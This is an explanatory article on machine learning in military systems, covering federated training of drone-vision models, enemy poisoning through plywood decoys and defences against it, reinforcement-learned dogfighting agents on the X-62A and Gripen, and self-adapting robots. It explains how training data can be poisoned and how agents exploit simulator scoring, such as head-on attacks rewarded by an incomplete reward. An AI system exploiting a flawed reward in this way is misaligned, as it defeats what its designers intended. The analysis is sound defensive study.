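Scaleout's further step is federated learning between battalions, each with its own ground station. According to Scaleout, when one battalion meets a new kind of camouflage, detection improves for every other unit in the next training cycle. Scaleout's brochure *Sovereign Edge AI* (May 2026) says the company has run federated training across several sites in live exercises with real drone video. It presents this as proof that the product is more than a prototype, but gives no accuracy figures to support the claim.

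The usual way to combine the changes is federated averaging, in which a site with more training samples has more influence. Suppose that one weight in a recognition model sets how strongly a straight dark edge counts as a sign of a vehicle. Three sites train on their own pictures and propose new values:

- the first site, with 100 samples, proposes 2.0
- the second site, with 300 samples, proposes 1.0
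- the third site, with 600 samples, proposes 0.5

The server multiplies each value by the site's number of samples, adds the results and divides by the total:

(100 × 2.0 + 300 × 1.0 + 600 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.8

It does the same for every other weight and sends the combined model back to all three sites.

The average may not suit any site well. If the first site is in a town and the other two are in open country, 2.0 may have been right for the town, but that site now receives 0.8. Scaleout criticises central training because averaged data obscure local patterns. Averaging weights can have the same effect, although a site can reduce it by training the shared model a little further on local pictures. But its model then differs from the other sites' models, so the army has more versions to test and keep track of.

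### When the enemy supplies some of the data

The enemy controls much of what an army's cameras record on a battlefield, so it can arrange scenes to mislead a model trained on that footage. A truck maker that trains a model on its own vehicles' records can usually assume that nobody has arranged the road this way. Computer scientists call the deliberate corruption of training data "poisoning", and in war the enemy can do it without breaking into a computer.

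Suppose the enemy puts up plywood decoys across the third site's area. Annotators looking down at them through a drone's camera take them for vehicles and label them accordingly. Training on these labels raises the site's value for the weight from 0.5 to 5.0, and the server computes

(100 × 2.0 + 300 × 1.0 + 600 × 5.0) ÷ 1,000 = 3.5

All three sites receive the new model, which now treats fences and the edges of roofs as strong evidence of a vehicle. The first two sites have never recorded a decoy. Every person and program involved worked as intended, but the server received only a number, with nothing to show that it came from plywood decoys.

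The selection of frames can make this worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 frames (1 per cent) show decoys. If the software looks for unfamiliar objects and picks 200 frames for labelling, 80 of them might show decoys, which is 40 per cent of the new training set. The same concentration can help the defenders if an annotator notices the plywood and labels the objects as decoys, because the model then gets 80 examples from which to learn the difference. The result depends on the annotator's judgement of a blurred object behind enemy lines, which nobody can inspect up close.

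Jamming gives the enemy a second way to influence the average. Hellander told TechRadar that if part of the network fails, training can continue with the sites that remain reachable. The average then leaves out data from the sites that were cut off. If jamming cuts off the second site while the third still has its decoys, the average of the remaining two is (200 + 3,000) ÷ 700, or about 4.6. Without any decoys, losing the second site would have moved the average only from 0.8 to about 0.7.

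### Limiting the damage from a bad update

The server can replace the average with the median, the middle of the three values. The median is 1.0 with honest data and 2.0 with the decoys, well below the average of 3.5. However, a site with 100 samples then counts as much as one with 600. Weighting the median by samples would remove the protection in this example, because the third site holds more than half of the samples and its 5.0 would become the median.

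Another defence is to cap how far any site can move a weight in one round. If the shared value starts at 1.0 and the cap is 1.0, the third site's 5.0 counts as 2.0 and the average comes to 1.7. The honest proposals all fall within the cap, so it would not have changed their average of 0.8. But the decoys are still standing in the next round, when the third site's value can count as up to 2.7, and the average reaches about 2.1. The cap therefore slows the damage and gives people time to notice it, but does not stop it.

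Both defences have the same problem, and it applies to Scaleout's example of the battalion and the new camouflage. A server that receives only weights cannot reliably distinguish the first unit to meet a real change at the front from a unit that the enemy has deceived, because both will propose unusual values. If the server discounts unusual proposals, the lesson about camouflage spreads slowly or not at all, but if it accepts them, one deceived battalion can mislead the rest. Before choosing a setting, an army would have to decide which error would do more harm, and the answer could change during a war.

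People can also check a model in ways other than inspecting its weights. Hellander says that model updates need to be secured, validated and audited. A benchmark test would catch the model with the value 3.5 if the test pictures included plenty of fences and roofs, but it would probably miss a fault that appears only with an object missing from those pictures. Shadow mode uses fresh pictures from the front, so it can reveal that the old and new models give different results for an object, but a person still has to find out which result is right.

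Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout has partnered with the company AI Verse to combine computer-generated training data with federated learning. Despite the article's title, the partnership concerns training and improving models close to where the data are collected. Generated images make training somewhat less vulnerable to the enemy, who cannot plant plywood decoys in them. However, designers can only generate what they have thought of, which may not include a new deception.

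A drone cut off by jamming keeps running the "last approved model", so it misses corrupted updates as well as useful ones. Scaleout's platform keeps numbered versions, so an operator who discovers the fault could presumably restore an earlier model on the drones still in contact. Hellander wants armies to know which model ran on each machine, what produced it and who approved it. With that record, investigators could trace the value of 5.0 to the third site, whose staff would then have to recheck their pictures.

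## Air combat software that learned its own tactics

In the Ukrainian and Swedish systems, software learns to recognise vehicles, while people still decide how a drone should attack them. Air combat is the best-documented military case of software also learning tactics. Since 2019, companies working for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) have trained programs, called agents, to decide when a fighter jet should turn, how close it should get and from which side it should shoot. The agents fought in a simulator in 2020 and began to fly a real jet in 2022, but they learned almost entirely on the ground against simulated opponents.

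### Trial and error in a simulator

The agents learned through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A simulator gives the agent a list of numbers describing both aircraft, and the agent responds with settings for the flight controls. The simulator then calculates where both aircraft will be a moment later, adds any points earned and produces the next list. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a Lockheed Martin agent that chose control settings 50 times per simulated second. A five-minute engagement, the longest allowed, therefore took 15,000 decisions. A single training run included tens of thousands of engagements.

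An untrained agent rarely aims its nose at the opponent, so it earns almost no points and has little to learn from. Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards for actions that pilots consider useful, such as turning towards the opponent or getting behind it, and a penalty for flying too low. Experts, including a former pilot, watched recordings of the agent's fights, and the team revised the rewards until the behaviour looked right. People therefore had a large influence on the manoeuvres, although nobody wrote them.

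In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) point out that extra rewards can also encourage behaviour that nobody intended. They worked at the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that ran the contest for DARPA. For their own agents, they preferred to start with an easy task and make it harder as the agent improved.

### Opponents that improve together

An agent that trains against one fixed opponent learns to beat only that opponent. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Researchers had already used reinforcement learning to beat human experts at games such as Go.

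To see how this affects a tactic, suppose a simulator for the supply robot with two roads also contains an enemy observer, who can watch one road per trip and always has the robot shelled if it takes that road. A trip on the north road still earns 8 points if the road is unwatched, but −12 if it is watched. A trip on the south road earns 6 or −14. The observer's reward is the robot's score with the sign reversed.

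The first robot always goes north, so the first observer learns to watch the north road. The next robot learns to go south, and the next observer learns to watch the south road. If each side trained only against the other's latest version, they might repeat this cycle indefinitely. Engineers therefore keep frozen copies of old versions and train each new one against a mixture of them. In this small game, both sides do best by being unpredictable. The robot takes each road half the time, the observer watches the north road on 55 per cent of trips, and the robot averages −3 points. That score is poor, but a robot that always went north would average −12 against an observer who had learned its habit. The robot learned to vary its route without a programmer writing a rule for it.

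DeMay and colleagues trained their best agent in much the same way. Each new version fought saved, unchanging copies of earlier versions, and it met the more skilful ones more often. Once it won often enough, the program added a copy of it to the set of opponents and continued training. In addition to self-play, the Lockheed team used thirty other opponents, some of which imitated rival companies' agents.

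### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from autumn 2019 to August 2020 to find out whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Eight teams trained agents for one-on-one fights between simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The agents first fought opponents built by the Johns Hopkins laboratory and later fought each other. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed's agent 16 to 4 in the final.

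Heron's agent then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, as DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) confirms. Pope and colleagues report that the runner-up, Lockheed's agent, also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, which Banger had taken, by five fights to none.

The simulator made this easier than it would have been in a real fight. It gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, and the opponent's remaining "health", without sensor error. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the agent had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment".

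Speed also helped the agents, though perhaps less than officials have suggested. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that a very good pilot takes a few tenths of a second to do something and an AI takes a microsecond. The Lockheed agent of 2020 chose an action every 20 milliseconds, about ten times faster than the pilot in Kendall's comparison. Some of the victories may therefore owe more to fast, precise aiming than to better tactics.

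The contest rules did not let the agents learn during the tournament, so Heron's model was frozen when it met Banger. Only Banger, the human pilot, changed his tactics. He began with standard manoeuvres and then tried to work out the agent's methods, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, and he survived longer in each round. In the fifth fight, he avoided the quick opening attacks by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but he lost without scoring a hit. Five fights are too few to tell whether he would have found a way to beat the agent. An enemy air force with months to study the same frozen policy would have a better chance of finding one.

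### Why the winning agent attacked head-on

Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a US news organisation. Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other in training, and they may fire the gun only from certain angles. The agent did not have to follow either rule. The distance rule prevents accidents, but it is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

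The Center for Public Integrity linked the tactic to the agent's lack of a self-preservation instinct, but the scoring offers a more direct explanation. According to Pope and colleagues, the simulator fired no bullets, and an agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of the agent's nose. Damage accumulated four times as fast at 1,000 feet as at 2,500. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, but not for flying into wreckage.

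Lockheed's agent also took head-on shots, in its case because of how its designers set the rewards. It contained three separately trained policies, plus a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. The policy for getting behind an opponent earned points for its position relative to the opponent's tail. The designers left that reward out for the two "shooter" policies, and both learned to attack from any side, including head-on.

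An invented example shows how such an omission can lead an agent to prefer the worse tactic. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and anything else 0. In 100 simulated fights, a head-on attack wins 80 and loses 20, for 60 points. A patient approach from behind wins 70, loses 15 and draws 15, for 55 points, so the agent learns to attack head-on. But the simulator leaves out debris, which in real fights would bring down the attacker in 20 of its 80 victories. If those count as 0, the head-on attack scores only 40 points and the patient approach is better. Another million fights in the same simulator would not reveal the error, because the head-on attack would still score about 60 points per 100 fights.

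### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In early December 2022, developers loaded their AI agents onto it and flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). ACE stands for Air Combat Evolution, the programme that the simulated contest had prepared for. The opponents and weapons on those first flights were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. The team found some differences from the simulator but no major problems.

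By September 2023, the agents had flown against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. Kohler's Air Force article, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), reports a total of 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That distance was about twenty times the 100 feet at which Heron's agent had sometimes flown from its opponent, so the flights did not test its winning tactic at such close range.

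Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win–loss record for national security reasons. A few months earlier, after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Kendall had said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear whether he meant flights or simulations. The public evidence supports the claim that a learned policy can fly a fighter through a dogfight under supervision, but it does not show how good the policy's tactics were.

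### What changed between flights

Kohler says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. That figure does not measure learning, which changes weights rather than lines of code. At least some of the code dealt with safety, since Breaking Defense reports that the team worked on safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day.

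Retraining also changed the software's weights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* says engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning, although it does not separate retraining from updates to the flight control laws. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built that limit into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved at once. The agent's tactics changed, but the pilots had identified the problem and proposed the solution, and training only produced a policy that followed it.

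Accounts of the X-62A tests describe engineers who changed the software on the ground between flights and loaded it before take-off, so each agent very probably flew with frozen weights. An Air Force article by Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, might suggest that the aircraft learns in the air, because it says the aircraft can "develop and test flying capabilities in real-time". The tests were a form of fleet retraining, done very quickly and on a single aircraft.

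The people who checked each change had unusually good conditions. A safety pilot could disengage the AI at any moment, whereas some designs rely on a simpler program that overrides the learned policy at a set limit. The team also trained the agents to respect combat training rules and keep a clear line of fire, which Heron's agent had not been required to do. But in April 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the test pilot school, said there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning as fit to fly.

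### Newer flights in the United States and Sweden

The dogfights over Edwards left out much of what makes a real air battle hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a US Air Force test pilot, objects that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative enemies and contested conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* later reported progress on the sensors. In a campaign named HAVE HEAT, the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using data from an infrared sensor. The test pilot's other objections are harder to meet, because a pilot who plays the enemy in a test still follows safety rules.

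Lockheed has also flown an agent on the X-62A that learned to evade missiles. In statements quoted by The Aviationist (2026), the company says engineers tested updates within hours, loaded them onto the aircraft in the field, and could feed lessons from flights directly back into the software. *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, an article on the small aviation site BoltFlight, reports more than 100 test points and notes that the agent could fail millions of times in simulation but had to be right on the first attempt in the air. That is a practical reason to freeze the weights in flight, since an agent that learned from being hit would lose its aircraft before it learned much.

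Lockheed's figure of hours is for testing an update, by a team that already had an aircraft, a simulator and a safety case. The test pilot's paper describes assessing such software as a slow process, with rounds of simulation on ordinary computers and then on the aircraft's own hardware before any flight. These descriptions can both be accurate, since a small correction to a known task may take hours, while a new task has to go through the whole sequence.

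The German company Helsing has built an agent called Centaur for fights beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur had taken control of its Gripen E fighter, carried out complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The three flights took place from 28 May to 3 June 2025, and on the third Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a crew (The War Zone, *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*). The combat was simulated (Osborne, *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen*), and a safety pilot stood by (Airframer, *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat*, 2025). The pilot still decided whether to fire, so the Gripen was not acting as an autonomous weapon.

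Saab said the flights also tested how Centaur handled changed mission settings and missing data, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. A model with fixed weights can pass such a test if its training included similar changes, so passing would not show that Centaur learned in flight. Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning, which takes far more engagements than three flights can supply, so its weights were very probably fixed in the air. It is unclear whether engineers retrained it during the six days between the first and third flights. The claims about its performance come from the two companies that built and flew it and do not establish that it would have won a real fight.

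The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed ones, could bring such software into service. Kendall said the success of the X-62A programme contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. The new jets may not choose their tactics with a learned policy, however, because their makers could use machine learning for a few functions and hand-written rules for the rest. The public record examined so far does not show which functions use machine learning, or that any of the jets will change its own weights in flight.

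### What a simulator must contain

If an enemy adopts a new tactic, engineers must add it to the simulator before they can retrain an agent against it. Suppose the observer in the supply-robot game gets a drone and can watch both roads at once. The robot now comes under fire on every trip and, still choosing its road at random, averages −13 points. Retraining it in the old simulator would produce the same even split between the roads, however long the training ran, because the simulated observer still watches only one road at a time.

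The engineers have to add the drone to the simulator, including what it can see and when. They also have to give the robot an action that could help, such as driving at night, since it can only learn to use the actions it is given. Suppose a night trip earns 4 points because the robot drives slowly, and the engineers assume the drone cannot see in the dark. The retrained robot drives at night and averages 4 points in the simulator. But if the real drone carries a thermal camera, each night trip earns 4 − 20 = −16, which is worse than the −13 the robot earned before retraining.

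Air combat simulators have many more places for such errors. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open-source simulator for fights beyond visual range in which users can configure the aircraft, sensors, weapons and opponents. The policy sets a heading, an altitude and a speed and decides when to release a weapon. It could therefore learn a new approach route, but it could not learn to send a decoy ahead unless engineers added that action. Self-play can discover an enemy tactic before a real enemy uses it, which is an advantage over waiting for combat footage, but only if the simulated opponent has the equipment and actions needed to try it.

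Much of the necessary information is hard to get in a war. An air force may know that the enemy has a new missile without knowing its range or how well it follows a turning target. If engineers assume too short a range, the agent will learn to fly too close. Training can make such mistakes worse than chance would suggest because it selects for the highest score. Among many tactics of about equal value, it will tend to pick the one whose score the simulator inflates most.

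Pope and colleagues also found that the same agent's outputs differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes added up enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected rounding and solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimals. The problem was easier to trace because the two runs should have been identical. When a real aircraft departs from its simulated path, engineers also have to consider wind, sensor errors and the other pilot.

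Engineers can reduce the dependence on any one assumption by varying the simulator during training. In the invented dogfight, they might vary the share of head-on victories in which debris destroys the attacker from none to half. The average would be a quarter, or 20 of the 80 wins, so the agent would learn to prefer the patient approach even though nobody knew the true figure. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from Norway's defence research institute, describes a system that goes further by training agents in several different simulators, in the hope of making them less sensitive to the faults of each. But if all the simulators leave out debris, the agent will learn the same mistake in each one.

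Training takes time too. In 2020, each of Lockheed's three basic policies took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the policy that chose among them took up to another week. Newer or additional computers would shorten that, and small corrections take less time. Somebody must still notice the enemy's new tactic, learn enough about it to model it, and check the retrained software, perhaps by asking friendly pilots to imitate the enemy in the air. Those pilots can reproduce only what their own side understands about the tactic, so a flight test may repeat any mistake in the simulation.

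## Robots that relearn how to move, and why tactics are harder

The air-combat agents learned their tactics on the ground and very probably flew with frozen weights. Robots that walk or fly have gone further in adapting on their own, and some recover from a broken leg or a clipped propeller within seconds or minutes. But these robots change how they move, not their tactics. A robot can try a new way of walking several times a minute and measure the result at once, whereas it may need hundreds of trips to judge a new route.

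### Finding a new gait after damage

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes an influential early method for robots to relearn how to move. Cully held a scholarship from France's defence procurement agency. The team's robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its own walking speed. Its gait, the repeated pattern of its leg movements, depended on 36 adjustable numbers, too many to search by trial and error on a real machine.

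The team therefore did most of the work beforehand in a simulator. They described each gait by the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground. Each leg had five possible values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A search program simulated millions of gaits and kept the best one it found for each combination. The library held about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed, and the team needed to compute it only once for each robot design.

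When the robot slows down unexpectedly, it tries a promising gait from the library, measures its speed and corrects the prediction. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then applies part of the correction to similar gaits. Suppose gaits A and B both rely on the left middle leg, while gait C hardly uses it, and the library lists predicted speeds of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.22 metres per second. The leg breaks, and the robot tries A but reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. If the model applies 80 per cent of the shortfall to B and 10 per cent to C, their predictions fall to 0.09 and about 0.20. The robot tries C next, measures 0.20 and stops, because no other gait has a higher predicted speed. It does this without testing B or working out which leg is broken.

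The real procedure also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops once a tested gait exceeds 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the library. Cully and colleagues shortened a leg, cut power to a leg, or removed one or two legs, and the robot typically recovered after eight trials, which took 66 seconds in total. A standard hand-designed gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second. With one leg missing, the robot moved at 0.04 metres per second using that gait and 0.21 using the new one.

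This is on-board learning, because the robot changes its stored estimates of what works. Nobody approves the new gait before the robot uses it, but the robot can only choose from a library that engineers could have inspected beforehand. The library also makes the search fast. When the team ran a standard version of the search directly on the 36 numbers, it found no gait that worked. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), a later six-legged robot had no library. It searched for a new gait in a model of its own body and regained its ability to walk within an hour.

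Outside a laboratory, nobody sets a robot upright between trials. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) addresses this problem in simulation by starting each short test from whatever position the previous one left the robot in.

### Adapting to terrain with frozen weights

In *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) chose a method that needs no trials. They reasoned that an inexperienced robot placed on rocks might damage itself before collecting even three to five minutes of walking data. They trained the software for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot entirely in simulation and then froze its weights.

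During training in simulation, a network compressed facts such as the friction of the ground, the weight of the load and the strength of the motors into eight numbers for the walking policy. A real robot cannot look up these facts, but it can compare what it told its joints to do with what they did, so an estimator learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement. For example, a command that moves a foot 10 centimetres on concrete might move it only 7 in mud. After a few such shortfalls, the estimator's numbers shift towards values that went with soft ground in training, and the policy adjusts the robot's gait to suit.

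The estimator updates its estimate ten times a second, and the robot adapts in less than one second. In real-world trials, the robot never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on steps down a hiking trail and 80 per cent on a pile of cement or pebbles. When the robot leaves the mud, the estimate changes again and the robot returns to its earlier gait. The model stays frozen throughout, as it does when the supply robot uses a record of its last five trips, so the engineers' copy of the software still matches the one in the field.

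### Legged robots and drones in 2025 and 2026

Research on damaged robots has since moved from searching a library of gaits towards training policies on simulated faults, according to *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026). In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots with two or four legs and sometimes wheels. The policy can use many seconds of past movement, compared with half a second in Rapid Motor Adaptation.

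When the team locked one knee of a four-legged robot in mid-walk, it tipped forwards, shifted its balance back and was walking on the other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place at first, then swung its thighs widely and moved forward after 7 to 8 seconds, although a caption in the paper gives tens of seconds. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first trial. It kept its memory of the fall between trials and walked stably by the third. The controller's weights stayed the same throughout.

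In simulation, on ten robot designs it had not trained on, the policy covered an average of 96 per cent of the distance to its goal, and 98 per cent after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specially for each robot reached 99 per cent. Skild AI, the company that developed the policy, demonstrated the recoveries on real machines without giving a success rate.

Other teams report similar speeds, and also failures. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a policy identifies a change in its robot's body within half a second and adjusts the robot's gait. *PolyMorph* (2026) describes a single policy that controls a range of legged robots. It coped with a disabled leg but failed in a two-legged configuration, where the robot lost its balance on its point-like feet.

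Frozen policies have adapted just as quickly on drones. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and then trained one small policy to imitate them all. It flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and adapted within milliseconds. It also recovered after the team hit a hovering drone hard enough to tilt it by more than 90 degrees. In *MAVEN* (2026), a drone flew the same course three times, and its path hardly changed even though researchers added magnets between flights that raised its weight from 330 to 550 grams.

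Two projects at the University of Zurich do change the weights while a drone is in use. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raised a drone's top speed on a back-and-forth course from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. Their program allowed a faster pace only while the predicted deviation from the path stayed within a set limit. When they clipped the propellers and added weight, the drone at first strayed far from its path, but one update, computed in about nine seconds, removed most of the error. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduced a drone's error on a figure-eight from about 41 to 9 centimetres in changing wind, and from 52 to 12 centimetres with a cut propeller.

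Both teams measured the drone's position with cameras around the flight area and ran the learning on a computer on the ground. A battlefield has no such cameras, and jamming could cut the link to the computer. Xing and colleagues warn that a drone relying on its own sensors might mistake noise for a real change in how it flies and then update its policy wrongly. An enemy who interferes with satellite navigation could presumably cause the same error on purpose.

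Ren and colleagues' program changed how fast the drones flew along a given path and how accurately they followed it, but it could not choose a different path, so the drones learned nothing about tactics.

### Why feedback on tactics is scarce

A drone that receives 50 commands a second produces about 5,000 comparisons between predicted and actual motion in 100 seconds. During training, the simulator scored Kumar and colleagues' policy at every time step on ten terms, including forward speed, wasted effort and slipping feet. A supply robot that makes two runs a day gets one result from each run, so it would need almost seven years to collect 5,000 results. Each result arrives only at the end of the run and does not show which of the robot's many choices mattered.

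Failure also does less damage when a robot is learning to move than when it is learning tactics. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid learned a swinging motion from scratch within 15 minutes, while a robot arm protected and guided it. A mine that destroys a supply robot probably destroys its records too, so the central office may not know whether a mine, a shell or a flat battery stopped the robot.

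Conditions also change for different reasons. A missing leg stays missing, so a gait that works around it today should still work tomorrow. But if an observer follows the robots to the south road, the robots' new estimate becomes wrong soon after they learn it.

An army could try to shorten the search by preparing a library of tactics, as Cully and colleagues did with gaits. Or it could train a policy against thousands of simulated enemies so that, once frozen, the policy could infer from a few encounters which kind it was facing. For either method, the simulator would have to predict how enemies behave, which is the same difficulty as in air combat. Engineers can simulate walking from known physics, but Liu and colleagues still had to design the range of simulated robots by hand. They list this as a limitation because it may be hard to do for other tasks.

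### How many runs it takes to compare two roads

Suppose the front has become more dangerous, and a run now succeeds 30 per cent of the time on the north road and 40 per cent on the south road. Nobody knows these figures, so the army has to compare results to discover that the south road is better, and results on both roads will vary by chance from week to week.

Statisticians usually set two standards for such a comparison. If the roads are in fact equally good, the test should report a difference no more than 5 per cent of the time, which is the significance level. If the difference is real, the test should detect it 80 per cent of the time, which is its power. These standards correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula:

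runs per road = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The army needs 353 runs on each road, or 706 in all. One robot making one run a day on each road would take 353 days. A fleet making 200 runs a day, somewhat fewer than the reported total for all of Ukraine's ground robots, would take 3.5 days.

A French parliamentary committee put the average time for countermeasures in Ukraine at six weeks. The single robot's 353 days would cover more than eight such periods. In six weeks, the robot would make 42 runs on each road, and a test on so few runs would detect the difference only about one time in six.

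An army can act before it has statistical proof. After those 42 runs on each road, the south road would have the better record about four times in five, and a commander might reasonably accept those odds. The supply robot's one-line learning rule requires even less evidence, and made it turn south after three shelled trips in a row. But where 60 or 70 per cent of runs fail, such streaks are common on both roads, so the robot would often switch for no good reason.

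Large differences show up much sooner. If 20 per cent of runs succeeded on one road and 80 per cent on the other, the formula gives about seven runs per road, which one robot could complete in a week. A machine could therefore learn by itself to avoid a disastrous road, but it would probably miss a modest improvement.

Tactics also involve more than two options. Two roads, four times of day and three group sizes make 24 combinations. Testing each one 353 times would take 8,472 runs, or 42 days for the fleet. The enemy would, on average, find a countermeasure in the same six weeks. With so many comparisons, some combinations would also look better than others purely by chance.

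### Why the fleet's four days are optimistic

The formula assumes that each run is independent. But runs on the same road on the same day share the same weather and enemy observer, so one alert gun crew can ruin dozens of them. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs in a group and r measures how closely their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. Here m is 100, the number of runs the fleet makes on each road per day. If r is only 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95. The army then needs about 2,100 runs per road, which takes 21 days instead of 3.5.

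A large fleet also covers many places with different roads, so pooling its results can produce advice that is wrong for some of them. Suppose half of the runs take place in a sector where the northern route succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the southern route 30 per cent. In the other sector, the figures are 10 per cent for the north and 50 for the south. The pooled averages are 30 per cent for the north and 40 for the south, so a central office that looked only at those averages would send every robot south, even in the first sector, where the northern route is much better. The office could analyse the sectors separately, but it would then have only half as many runs for each.

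Even the basic test, with 353 runs on each road, would produce about 247 failures in the north and 212 in the south. If every failure destroyed a robot, the army would lose about 459 robots to learn which road is better. At that rate, a single robot would last between one and two runs on average, so it could complete the 353-day test only if most failures just forced it to turn back.

The enemy also sees the test. If it sees 100 robots a day on each road, it has good reason to bring up more guns, and by the time the army finishes its count, the figure might be accurate only for the previous week. Fleet retraining greatly shortens the wait for evidence, but no amount of data from one week can show how the enemy will respond in the next.

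### Forgetting old conditions

A machine that keeps learning for months may lose skills it learned earlier. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights are used in many situations, so an update for one can spoil the response to another. In a simple case, one weight sets how high a robot lifts its feet, and the right value is 2 for gravel and 5 for deep snow. A winter of updates moves the weight from 2 to 5. In spring, the robot steps far too high on gravel, and its software has no record of the old value.

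In war, an enemy can bring back old conditions. If a weapon can no longer recognize last year's camouflage after a year of learning about newer kinds, the enemy can hide from it by using the old nets again.

Xing and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping data from earlier flights and training on all of it. Their policy also receives an estimate of the current conditions, so it can respond differently to different winds without changing its weights. When a familiar wind returned, the drone recovered in about one second, while a system that had to relearn the wind took about five.

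Large models may forget less than small ones when they learn new skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared small policies trained from scratch with large models already trained on many pictures, texts and robot movements, and found that the large ones kept their old skills much better. Two months later, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argued that existing tests systematically overestimate this resistance. Neither paper covers an opponent who deliberately changes the conditions.

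### Losing the ability to learn

A network that learns for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes training networks on thousands of tasks in a row, based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained with standard methods lost plasticity, in some cases severely.

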